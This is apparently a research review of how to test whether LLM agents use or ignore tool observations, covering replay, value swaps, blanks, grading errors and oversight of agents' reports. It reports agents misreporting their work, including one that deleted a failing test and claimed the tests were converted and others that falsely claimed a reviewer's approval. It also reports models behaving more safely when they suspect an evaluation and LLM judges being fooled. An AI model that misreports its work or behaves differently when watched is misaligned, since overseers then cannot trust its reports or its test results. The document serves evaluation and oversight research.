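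Checking that restored copies of an environment behave identically can miss differences from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always behaved identically, but when tools failed 20% of the time, they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states. The saved state didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

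Comparing the copies with each other would never have revealed this error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to report how often an unedited replay matches the original run. They found no such figure in any of the replay studies they reviewed.

Changing what an agent reads is different from changing what happened. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight, and a tester edits the tool's reply to show the right one. The agent now reads that it booked the right flight, but the wrong booking is still in the system, and a later tool call may reveal it. Editing the reply isolates the effect of the message. To measure the effect of the mistake itself, the tester has to go back to a point before the booking and let the agent continue from there.

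## When do these tests wrongly accuse an agent?

A test gives a false positive when it counts an observation as ignored even though the agent used it, had good reason to doubt it, or never received it. This usually happens because an unchanged answer is treated as proof that the agent ignored the observation. Null edits and repeat runs show how much answers vary by chance, but they don't show why an answer stayed the same after the evidence changed.

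### The prior and the observation agree

Suppose `get_fx_rate` returns 1.08, which is also the rate the model would give without the tool, and the agent answers 1.08. A tester then blanks the tool's output, and the agent answers 1.08 from memory. The tester might conclude that the agent had never used the tool's output.

If an agent gives the same answer when an observation is replaced with a blank, it could have answered without the observation, but it may still have used it. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two causes, each of which would have been enough alone. If two lit matches land in a haystack at the same moment, the hay would have burned with only one of them, but that doesn't mean either match did nothing.

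Swapping the tool's value for a different one is a better test because it makes the tool and the agent's memory disagree. An agent that reports the tool's value whenever it gets one, and otherwise falls back on memory, will then give a different answer from an agent that always answers from memory.

| What the tool returns | Agent that falls back on memory | Agent that always uses memory |
|---|---|---|
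| 1.08 (original) | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Nothing (blank) | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 1.21 (swap) | 1.21 | 1.08 |

Only the swap distinguishes the two agents. The blank does reveal a fault in the first agent, which should have said that it couldn't find today's rate. But an agent that handles missing evidence badly may still follow the evidence it receives.

Observations can also overlap. The agents Zhang and Li tested often chose a deleted gene by ruling out the other three options, even with the gene names hidden. They still followed nearly every swap on those questions, so a tester who used only blanks would have wrongly accused many runs that were following the data.

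A test can also wrongly accuse an agent when its answer format gives the agent no way to decline. After Zhang and Li deleted a gene called TMPRSS2 from the data, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the gene was absent but still gave the expected answer, calling it "a low-confidence extrapolation". When they added an option saying the data were insufficient, the model chose it on the same data. A blank test should therefore always include a way to decline.

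Some blanks also leave the agent with usable evidence. In two of the synthetic genetics problems, Zhang and Li shuffled genetic or trait data between samples to destroy the relationship the agent had to measure. The agents fitted a model and reported no effect, but never said that the signal was gone. A score that requires an explicit warning counts these runs as failures. Yet "no effect" is a fair reading of shuffled data, so the tester should accept that answer or remove the data altogether.

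### The agent has good reason to doubt the value

RHO is the gene for rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells. Zhang and Li swapped its activity values between rods and cones in the data, then asked which cells use it. Claude Sonnet 5 found an activity of about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods. It concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods, saying it had relied on known biology rather than the RHO data.

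The test counts this as a failure to follow the swap, even though the agent read the evidence, explained why it rejected it, and correctly concluded that something was wrong with the column.

Whether such doubt is reasonable depends on how likely each answer was beforehand and how often the source makes mistakes. Let q be the probability that the agent's original answer is right, and r the probability that the swapped answer is right, both before the agent sees the data. Let e be the probability that the source would point to the swapped answer by mistake if the original one were right. If the source would almost certainly point to the swapped answer when that answer is right, the odds in favor of the original answer after seeing the data are about:

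(q / r) × e

Suppose an agent is 99.99% sure that rods rather than cones use RHO, and expects a labeling error like this in one dataset in 1,000. The odds are then 9,999 × 0.001, or about 10 to 1, in favor of rods, so the agent should keep its answer. But an agent has little reason to think today's euro rate is more likely to be 1.08 than 1.21, so with the same error rate, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the tool.

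*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a matching pattern in experiments. Tools did most of their damage when a model already had stronger support for its own answer than the tool could be expected to add. An ideal agent would therefore not follow every swap.

Justified doubt probably explains only a minority of the swaps that agents failed to follow in Zhang and Li's study, since the agents never mentioned a conflict in most of those runs. Zhang and Li also object that the agents doubted exactly the evidence that contradicted the expected answer. Some of this selective doubt is reasonable, because a surprising value is more likely to be an error. A tester could check for bias by planting an equally odd value that favors the expected answer and seeing whether the agent questions it too.

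The better approach is to avoid the problem by choosing swaps that an informed reader has no reason to reject. In Yang and colleagues' search experiment, agents adopted plausible false answers more than five times as often as answers taken from unrelated questions. A tester who used only unrelated answers might have concluded that the agents ignored their search results.

Yang and colleagues chose plausible false answers, using values that had once been true or that people could easily confuse with the correct one. They fixed a false answer for each question before having a language model rewrite the search results so that the false answer fitted the surrounding text. For the code tool, they multiplied or divided each number by 1 + p/100. The milder errors used values of p from 1 to 100, so a result of 200 might become 210 or, at most, 400. The researchers also reversed the sign in half of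 the problems. Agents rejected those results much more often, so a tester who wants a plausible swap should avoid reversing the sign.

A tester can plausibly change an exchange rate from 1.17 to 1.21 if the agent's other sources agree with the new value. Well-established facts, such as the role of RHO, have no plausible alternative. For these, the tester can hide the names or invent the subject matter so that the agent has no strong prior belief about the answer.

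Even a carefully chosen replacement for a tool's output will sometimes look wrong to an agent, so the score needs a separate category for justified doubt. A fair rule would require the agent to tell the user what the tool returned and give a specific reason for rejecting it. "The tool returned 117, which is far outside the euro's normal range" would qualify, but answering 1.08 without mentioning the tool's result would not.

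With each answer, Zhang and Li's agents gave a confidence from 0 to 100, a short statement of the evidence and one of four judgments about whether the data supported the answer. These reports can indicate doubt, and so can extra tool calls. Yang and colleagues found that nearly every model made more calls when the code tool returned false results.

Doubt that appears only in a model's reasoning should not count as a warning, because the user may never see it. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted a false search result, 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user.

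An LLM judge needs explicit instructions about agents that openly reject a suspicious measurement. Zhang and Li's judge gave the RHO run 6 points out of 10 under an ordinary prompt, but only 2 under a prompt to grade how well answers rested on the agent's own analysis. The second prompt corrected the judge's tendency to reward ignored swaps, but it made no exception for such agents.

### Other evidence leads back to the original answer

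Suppose a tester changes the value that `get_fx_rate` returns to 1.21. The agent also searches the web, finds 1.17 on a central bank's site and answers 1.17, as it did in the original run. A test that compares only answers will wrongly flag the agent for ignoring the tool, even though the agent did what its user would want.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, shows how common this outcome can be. The researchers took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from multiple Wikipedia articles. They replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with accurate tool calls. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of replacement.

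The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% of those runs, or almost two thirds of the recoveries, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually missed fluent false statements.

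The 87.5% doesn't measure how often agents ignored observations or how often they checked carefully. An agent could have recovered because a later search returned the correct fact, because it remembered the fact, or because it had never relied on the altered output in that run. The questions also made recovery more likely, since the agents had already answered all of them correctly once.

The tester can check the log to see whether a later observation showed the agent the correct answer before it replied. If one did, the run isn't a clear case of ignoring evidence. Otherwise, the agent more likely got the answer from memory.

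A tester can run two versions of the test to check whether other evidence led an agent to keep its original answer. In the first, the tester swaps the answer in a single reply. In the second, every source available to the agent supports the swapped answer. Suppose the agent keeps its original answer in 80% of runs in the first version but only 15% in the second. Other evidence then probably explains most of the 80%, and the 15% is the better estimate of how often the agent disregards what it observes.

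Changing every source is hard because the tester may not have thought of every valid way to reach an answer. Two of Zhang and Li's 18 questions had a second defensible analysis. In one, the data recorded disease activity in several columns, so an agent could reasonably group the patients differently from the testers. No Claude run followed the swap on that question, and the test may have wrongly accused all of them. Excluding both questions raises the overall share of swaps followed only from 61% to 65%.

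### The contradicting evidence arrives too late

Some tests give an agent a false result and fail the agent if it relies on that result despite contrary evidence. To justify failing the agent, the tester has to show that the evidence arrived before the agent relied on the result.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that must change a customer's flight. The harness blocks the change, but the tool still returns "status: success". In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, then looks up the reservation and finds the old flight. In another, it looks up the reservation first and still makes the same false claim. Only the second agent had seen evidence against the claim when it told the customer.

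He and colleagues define two times for each run. T_E is the step at which the agent's context first contains enough evidence to refute the false result. T_S is the first later message or action that depends on the affected fact, whether or not the agent gets the fact right. This gives three cases:

- **Early:** T_E comes before T_S, so the agent could have used the evidence.
- **Late:** T_E comes after T_S.
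- **Absent:** the evidence never appears in the run.

Evidence counts against the false result only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative, concerns the same item and the same request, and is unaffected by the tester's edit. It must also be enough, together with what the agent knows, to refute the claim. In one test, the harness changed an option on a product that a customer had ordered. A catalog page listing the product's valid versions refuted the change only once the agent had seen which version the customer had bought.

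The study tested five models in simulated airline and retail services, for 1,191 runs with a planted fault. In every case, the agent could discover the error through a normal tool call before using the false result. In the main set of 141 runs with the blocked flight change, the agent adopted the false success message in 101. It saw the unchanged reservation before first using the message in 17 of those runs, saw it afterward in 27 and never saw it in 57.

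So 44 runs contained both the error and the evidence against it, but only 17 can fairly be accused of relying on the message despite that evidence. The agents' later behavior supports this distinction. By the end, 26 of the 27 that saw the evidence late had stopped endorsing the false claim, while 14 of the 17 that saw it early were still endorsing it. Most of the late group had failed to check in time but responded to the evidence once they had it.

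Models with the same adoption rate can also behave differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the false success message in every run, but DeepSeek never looked up the reservation afterward, whereas Terra did so too late in 20 of 25 runs. These runs barely test how either model treats contrary evidence that arrives on time, since Terra had it in only two runs and DeepSeek in none.

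An agent that sees the evidence late can still be at fault for what it does afterward. With the altered product option, 20 of 32 agents that saw the evidence late still endorsed the error at the end. In another test, the harness changed the date of a return flight so that it came before the outbound flight. The same tool output showed the contradiction, yet the agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs. Late evidence can't explain this result, though the agents may have missed what the two dates implied.

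A developer can influence when the evidence appears. He et al. removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again after changing it. The number of runs with early evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. The cue mattered, but it could have affected the agents in other ways, so this result doesn't show that early evidence alone prevented the errors.

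Automated graders make this kind of false accusation more likely. He and colleagues told an LLM judge what each planted fault was and what would refute it. In runs with a fault that the agent had not adopted, the judge still accused the agent in 16 of the 20 cases where it gave a verdict. In runs without a fault, it accused the agent in 5 of 32. The judge often seems to have mistaken the presence of a false result for the agent's reliance on it.

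A tester should therefore record both times for every run and report the number of runs with early evidence next to the adoption rate. If no runs had early evidence, the test can't show whether the agent ignores contrary evidence, however often it adopts the false result.

### The evidence never reaches the model

*Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2026) found that the harness can change what a software agent believes about its environment, even when the model and task stay the same. For example, `get_fx_rate` might return an alphabetical table of 150 currencies, which the harness cuts off before the US dollar. If the agent then answers 1.08, it has invented a result, but it has not ignored the correct rate, which it never saw.

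In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) measured where such answers go wrong. Their agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. The harness either put the program's report into the agent's context or saved it to a file and gave the agent a table of contents, leaving the agent to open the parts it needed.

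The program always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulations. They also searched every tool result that the agents had received. For questions with a numerical answer, this let them divide each run into stages without a human or LLM judge:

- **Build:** did the agent's simulation produce the correct value?
- **Exposure:** if so, did the agent see that value?
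- **Closure:** if it saw the value, did it choose the matching answer?

If p, s and c are the success rates at these stages, then

accuracy = p × s × c + u,

where u is the share of answers that were correct even though the agent had not seen the correct value. Only a failure of closure could mean that an agent ignored the value in front of it.

The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the report came as a file. Each stage's share of the change is averaged over the different orders in which the stages could be changed. The build figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from subtraction.

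| Model | Total | Build | Exposure | Closure | Correct without seeing the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −11.9 | +1.0 | −4.3 | −4.4 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.4 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −7.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −4.4 | +4.1 | −2.6 | −7.2 | +1.3 |

Closure was the largest loss for GPT-5.2, while exposure and closure contributed about equally for GPT-5.1. These figures are uncertain because they compare several runs with a single baseline run per model, and the net loss for GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also replayed 131 of GPT-5.2's runs from its first successful simulation, changing only how the report arrived. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the context and 61.8% with the file.

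The harness is not always at fault when an agent doesn't see a value. When an agent had computed the correct value but not seen it, it usually hadn't opened the report. This was true in 14 of 17 such cases for GPT-5.1 and six of seven for GPT-5.2. These agents can fairly be accused of skipping the report, but not of seeing the value and disregarding it.

The harness did withhold evidence in other cases. When it put reports directly into the context, it kept only the first and last 50,000 characters of any report longer than 100,000. The longest report had about 847,000 characters, so the agent would have received less than an eighth of it. In the original runs with files, a fault also left the table of contents empty for long reports. The researchers replaced those runs with ones that had a working table, because the originals could not fairly test whether agents would use it.

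An agent may fail closure without ignoring anything. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751, but GPT-5.1 never opened it. It read a file it had told the simulator to write, which gave the pH as 2.75065, then cut off the extra digits and chose 2.750. This was a copying error, and a different value in the file would probably have led to a different answer. GPT-5.2 made this mistake in 26 of the 35 runs where cutting off digits would lead to a wrong option, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it in one of 35.

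Telling the GPT agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them that the report was the authoritative source, and to read it before answering, nearly eliminated skipped reports and raised closure to about 99%. The agents had mostly relied on the wrong file, and could use the right value once they read the report.

Before accusing an agent, a tester should therefore check that the relevant value appears somewhere in what the model received, not just in what the tool produced. This search can mislead, because the same number can appear on a line about something else. Zhang and colleagues' automatic labels agreed with a manual reading on 52 of 58 runs. In most of the other six, a matching number from a different step or solution made it look as though the agent had produced or seen the correct value when it had not.

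## When do these tests miss an agent that ignores its observations?

A test gives a false negative when it clears an agent that ignored its observations. This tends to happen in two ways. An agent that never used the tool can appear to have shown good judgment because its answer stays the same when an observation is corrupted. An agent can also appear to have followed the evidence when its answer changes after an edit, even if something else about the edit caused the change.

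### Agents that never call the tool

A corrupted tool can't mislead an agent that never calls it, so that agent looks robust in a test that only counts how often corrupted tools cause errors.

Gurram's experiment with altered calls shows how much this can distort the results. Seven models each did the same tasks twice, once normally and once with a valid but wrong argument in the first tool call, and Gurram scored both runs with his validator.

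Over 1,085 pairs, the error rate rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. The models got 516 tasks right without the change but failed 286 of these with it. In 157 of the 286, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. The effect varied greatly between models.

| Model | Errors, normal run | Errors, altered call | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.1% | 89.1% | +36.0 |
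| o3-mini | 22.9% | 57.1% | +34.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.3% | 75.4% | +33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 62.3% | +32.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.7% | 58.3% | +24.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% | 69.7% | +2.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.6 |

Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so it almost never received a false result. It also got nearly everything wrong without any interference, which left only nine correct answers that could become wrong. It therefore ranks as the most robust model if we look only at the last column. GPT-4o-mini executed no call in 95 of its 175 altered runs, and in 79 runs it made at least one malformed call.

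When the altered run executed at least one tool call and none failed, errors rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, about twice the overall increase. Gurram selected these pairs of runs by what happened in the altered run, so the figure is not a clean causal estimate. Still, runs without working tool calls appear to have lowered the average increase considerably.

In an earlier analysis of Gurram's data, Gemini appeared to reject 95% of the corrupted arguments. Gurram later found that this rate mostly measured whether a model had called a tool at all, and he withdrew it. A small rise in errors is evidence of robustness only if the agent received the false result and still answered correctly.

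Swapping the value a tool returns can expose an agent that never calls the tool, but only if the new value differs from what the agent would answer from memory. Suppose the agent always answers 1.08 from memory, and the tester happens to replace the original value of 1.17 with 1.08. The agent will appear to have followed the swap. The tester can catch this by also checking the agent's answer on the original data, where it will say 1.08 instead of 1.17.

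### Scoring that doesn't register the change

Even when a false result changes the agent's answer, the scoring method may miss the change. Gurram scored the same 1,085 pairs in several ways. The table shows how many percentage points the altered call appeared to add to the error rate under each method.

| Scoring method | All pairs | Pairs where the altered run's calls all worked |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | +22.0 | +44.7 |
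| One LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Majority of three LLM judges | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| Text heuristic | −3.2 | −9.6 |

Corrupting a call slightly raised the agents' accuracy as measured by the text heuristic. An answer about the wrong city can still share words with the stored reference. The judges used the same references, so they could not distinguish a correct temperature from an incorrect one. For DeepSeek-V3, corrupting calls lowered errors by 6.3 points as measured by the three judges, but raised them by 32.6 points as measured by the validator.

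The judges did pass one check. In 351 pairs, neither run executed a tool, so the altered call could not have affected the answer. The judges' estimate for these pairs was −2.8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is some evidence that the judges don't report effects where none exist, but it doesn't show that they can detect real ones, since a judge that marked every answer wrong would also pass.

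A scoring method can also measure something real that has little to do with the corruption. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDrift*, had seven models act as financial advisers to ten users. At each of 23 steps, an agent looked up market data and news, then recommended a ranked list of three to five stocks. Every user had one session with accurate data and another with corrupted data. The corruption reversed the stocks' risk scores, so Tesla's went from 5, the riskiest, to 1, the safest. It also altered figures such as volatility, added slanted headlines, and listed a highly leveraged fund as low-risk.

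The researchers first scored the recommendations with a standard measure of ranking quality called NDCG. An expert grades each stock, and the grades count for less further down the list:

NDCG = [Σ grade(k) / log₂(k + 1)] / (the highest possible total)

Here, k is a stock's position in the list. On average, the score with corrupted data was 0.99 to 1.25 times the score with accurate data, depending on the model. By this measure, the corruption did no harm, so a tester might conclude that the agents had ignored the false data or wisely discounted it.

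The agents had largely followed the corrupted data. When they cited a stock that appeared in only one of the two sessions' recommendations, they repeated its false risk score 80% of the time. With corrupted data, 65% to 93% of the lists included at least one stock that was too risky for the user. NDCG did not reflect this because the expert's grades were the same for every user, and risky stocks had grades similar to those of safe ones. For example, replacing Verizon with Amazon barely changes the score, even though the difference in risk matters to a cautious investor.

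Wu and colleagues then gave zero to any stock that exceeded the user's risk limit. Scores with corrupted data fell to between 0.51 and 0.74 times those with accurate data, which confirms that the original measure had missed a real difference. However, the new measure penalizes the specific error that the corruption was designed to cause, so it might miss other kinds.

The 65% to 93% figure also overstates the harm from the corruption. Even with accurate data, 46% to 78% of the lists included an unsuitable stock, partly because the agents had only ten stocks to choose from and one unsuitable stock was enough for a list to be counted. A tester who reported only the corrupted sessions would have blamed the false data for many recommendations the agents would have made anyway.

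Automated log readers have a different weakness in that they can miss an error when the log contains no evidence against it. He and colleagues tested AgentRx, a tool that diagnoses agents' failures from their logs, on runs in which human reviewers had confirmed that the agent adopted a planted error. AgentRx detected 93% of these errors when evidence against the error appeared before the agent first used the affected fact, and 90% when it appeared afterward. When the evidence never appeared, AgentRx detected only 9%, even though it had a description of what would refute the error.

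If an agent receives a false success message and reports a booking as changed without looking it up, the log contains no contradiction. The tester knows the message was false, but someone reading the log sees a successful call followed by a matching report. A program that checked only the format of tool returns detected none of the planted errors that agents adopted, because those errors were well-formed.

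### Removing a tool also removes information

Some testers remove a whole tool and measure how much the agent's success rate falls. This is simpler than editing observations, but many tools both act on the environment and return observations about it. Removing such a tool takes away both functions, so the change in success rate may not show whether the agent was using the tool to act, to observe, or both.

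In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects for an agent that answers questions by writing database queries in SQL. The agent starts with a list of business terms, and a translator tool turns requests in those terms into SQL. The agent's instructions forbid it to list the database's contents directly, so the translator's SQL is also the only place it sees the real table and column names.

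The researchers ran the agent with the translator, with neither tool, and with a lookup that returned the real names behind the business terms but wrote no SQL. The effect of removing the translator then divides into two parts:

translator − neither = (translator − lookup) + (lookup − neither)

Each term is a success rate. The first part measures how much the translator raises or lowers success when the agent can get the names either way. The second measures how much access to the names raises it. The researchers ran each version three times on 332 tasks in two database systems, SQLite and BigQuery. The table gives some of the results, with the last three columns in percentage points.

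| Model and database | With translator | With lookup | With neither | Effect of removal | Translator's part | Names' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% | 3.2 | −8.4 | +11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8% | 83.1% | 58.2% | 6.6 | −18.3 | +24.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite with coded names | 79.0% | 87.4% | 22.2% | 56.8 | −8.4 | +65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0% | 57.9% | 9.6% | 35.4 | −12.9 | +48.2 |

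For Gemini on BigQuery, removing the translator lowered the success rate by 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The names helped the agent a great deal, but getting them through the translator took away much of that benefit. Because these two large effects partly cancel out, a tester who saw only the net change could easily conclude that the agent hardly used the tool.

On SQLite, Gemini could often do without the translator because the real names closely resembled the business terms. When the researchers replaced those names with meaningless codes, success without the translator fell from 76.8% to 22.2%. The agent could no longer guess what the translator would have shown it, though the translator was no better at writing SQL than before. Like Zhang and Li's hiding of gene names, this change shows how much the agent had relied on its prior.

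A large drop can also be misleading. Qwen lost 35.4 points on BigQuery without the translator, which suggests that it relied heavily on the tool's output. Yet its final query built on the translator's SQL in only about 11 of 197 tasks. It mostly took the names from the output and wrote the query itself, as it had been instructed to do. But an agent that was supposed to use the SQL and ignored it would also pass this test.

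The decomposition depends on how closely the lookup matches what the translator reveals. On SQLite, Gemini saw an average of 19.7 real column names with either tool, and it saw 90% of the necessary ones with the translator and 92% with the lookup. Part of the performance loss from the translator came from faults in this system. Excluding runs that failed because of malformed calls reduces the loss on SQLite from 8.4 points to about 5.3. The study is therefore better evidence about how to interpret tool removal than about whether translators are useful.

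### Runs that take a different path

In a long task, changing one observation can lead the agent to take different steps afterward. Its final answer may then differ for reasons that have little to do with the content of the edit.

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) show how quickly this can happen. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites, choosing each action from a list of those available on the page. They then removed the action it had chosen first and let it continue. At the next three steps, the original and edited runs chose the same element only 28.1%, 22.2% and 27.3% of the time. After one step, the two runs' pages had a similarity of 0.52, where 1 means that the pages contain the same words.

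Some of this divergence was inevitable because the edit forced the agent to choose a different first action. Live websites can also change between runs. A milder edit, such as changing a price, might cause less divergence. But once two runs are on different pages, a tester can't attribute a later difference directly to the edited text.

Blank tests are especially likely to miss an agent that ignores its observations if they count any changed answer as a proper response. Suppose an agent answers 1.08 from memory whatever rate `get_fx_rate` returns. When the tool returns nothing, the agent searches the web, finds an old article and answers 1.10. The agent passes because its answer changed, even though it ignores every rate the tool returns.

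Answers can also change without any edit, even when the average success rate is stable. In the study by Khoeurn and colleagues, Gemini's average success on SQLite varied by at most 2.2 points between identical rounds, but 19% to 20% of individual tasks switched between success and failure.

The evidence an agent sees can also vary between repeats of a test. When He and colleagues planted the same error several times for the same model and task, the agent saw the contrary evidence at different times in 11 of 89 groups of repeats. A single run can therefore suggest that an agent handles contrary evidence well when it only happened to look in the right place early.

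Examining the agent's next decision separately from the rest of the run can reduce this problem. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting harmful changes in an agent's memory, compares pairs of runs to check whether the next decision uses a different tool, different arguments or a different sequence of calls. It scores the later consequences separately. The next decision is a cleaner measure because fewer other things have had time to change. But it would not show whether the agent used an observation that it needs only at the end, such as a figure for the final report.

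A swap with a known target answer also helps, because an agent that switches to a different approach is unlikely to arrive at exactly 1.21 by accident. This helps less in multiple-choice tests. With four options, an agent that drops its original answer and picks one of the others at random will choose the swapped answer a third of the time.

### Reactions to the edit itself

An agent may respond to an edited observation because it looks strange. If `get_fx_rate` returns "#Zx!!" and the agent says the result is unreadable, it has handled that failure well. But the same agent might still answer 1.08 from memory when the tool returns an ordinary 1.17. The garbled value tests whether the agent notices that something is wrong, which is easier than accepting a plausible result that contradicts an equally plausible memory.

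A test that uses only explicit errors can also miss an agent that ignores its observations. Under the deployment prompt, Sethi and colleagues' main model gave dishonest replies only when the tool had not marked its failure as an error.

An agent that suspects it is being tested may also pass by checking its sources more carefully than it would for a real user. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) left GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments with simulated tool replies because the model was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

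*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, offers some evidence that models tend to act more safely when they suspect they are being tested. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected an evaluation, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since a more obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model remarked that it was in a simulated evaluation but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

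A model that can identify false material when asked won't necessarily do so during a task. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) tested this with invented concepts supported by fake search snippets. When asked directly whether a snippet was genuine, all but one of the models identified it as fake in 98% to 100% of trials, and the other did so in 80%. The paper contrasts these results with the main task, in which the models had to rank options. A direct question encourages a model to look for fakes, so the answer doesn't show whether an agent recognized an edit while it was working.

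A model may also notice something odd without mentioning it in the log. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while the models were writing them. All 19 models assigned lower probabilities to the text after the alteration, but they almost never reported any tampering. When they did mention something odd, they attributed it to an innocent cause such as a typo. The experiment altered the models' own words, so the results may not apply to tool outputs.

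Wu and colleagues found a similar gap with corrupted market data. None of the agents questioned the data's reliability in 1,563 turns, but reversed risk scores and randomly shuffled data produced different internal activity in one model, Gemma 3 12B. This is weak evidence that the model recognized the scores as false, because any two texts with different content can produce different activity. Testers have even less evidence when developers hide a model's reasoning. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched models' visible text for signs that they suspected a test, and notes that this search would miss suspicion in encrypted reasoning.

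Natural-looking swaps reduce these problems because the agent has less reason to treat the edited result differently from an ordinary one. Tao and Yin designed their altered replies to keep the original format and success status, stay relevant to the task, and contain a plausible false value. In the euro example, the tester would keep the currency codes and date, change 1.17 to 1.21, and adjust the day's percentage change to match.

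The tester can compare the swap with a null edit, which passes the reply through the same editing program but leaves the rate at 1.17. If the agent becomes suspicious or makes extra checks after the null edit too, it may be reacting to traces of the editing. If it continues normally after the null edit and answers 1.21 after the swap, the new rate most likely caused the change in its answer.

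## How should people who oversee agents use these tests?

The people who approve, review or investigate an agent's work can check the log of every run with little effort and run ablation tests on only a sample. A flag from either test is a reason to read the run, but it doesn't prove a fault, because most flags can be wrong when the fault is rare.

### What the agent's report leaves out

Developers often decide whether to accept an agent's work from the summary it writes at the end. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied these summaries in 5,851 coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls. According to Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026), the summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. They also drifted back toward the original plan, most strongly when the agent had abandoned it. The study's validation check failed, so the researchers call the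 summaries thin rather than false. A summary of about 60 actions has to leave most of them out, but a reader can't tell whether the agent ran a test without mentioning it or never ran it.

Serious misreporting is less common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, covers 8,600 real coding sessions and puts severe misrepresentation of success at around 2%. In one session, an agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It deleted a test it had failed to convert and mentioned the deletion in its reasoning. But it then reported "Integration Tests Converted", so a developer who relied on that line would not have known the test was gone.

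The measured harm is mostly wasted time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026), by a different Zhang, examined conversations in which an agent later admitted to a false report. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. These figures leave out false reports that nobody caught, which could do much more harm.

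Misleading reports can also hide defects, because they give the reader no reason to check the work again. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (2026), a post about their file-review benchmark, Smyth and colleagues write that runs whose reports overstated the work done missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that touched every file.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) divides the oversight of AI into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterward. Ungrounded reports can undermine all three. For example, an investigator who reconstructs an incident from the agent's account will repeat any step the agent invented.

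### Do reviewing agents check the record?

Some teams have a second agent review the first one's work, which helps only if the reviewer checks more than the first agent's report. The evidence is indirect but discouraging. In Advani's tests, LLM judges tended to accept confident closing messages as proof of success. In Smyth and colleagues' benchmark, using subagents increased the number of files covered but did not fix the misleading reports.

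In some of Transluce's sessions, the working agent falsely claimed that a review agent had approved its work. A harness can prevent this by recording the reviewer's decision and showing it directly to the person responsible.

The reviewer also needs to see the executed calls and their outputs. Even with these, its instructions matter. The judges that Zhang and Li tested had a shortened log but still rewarded agents for matching an outdated reference answer.

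### How much does one flag prove?

Suppose an agent ignores its evidence in 5% of runs. A test catches 80% of those runs but wrongly flags 10% of the others. The table shows what happens in 1,000 runs, including what a second test with the same error rates would add.

| Runs | Ignored the evidence | Did not ignore it | Share that ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged by the first test | 40 | 95 | 30% |
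| Flagged by both tests | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Flagged by at least one test | 48 | 180.5 | 21% |

Only about 30% of the first test's flags are right, because runs without the fault outnumber runs with it by 19 to 1. Each flag multiplies the odds of a real fault by 8 (0.80 / 0.10), so the odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19 after one flag and 64:19 after two.

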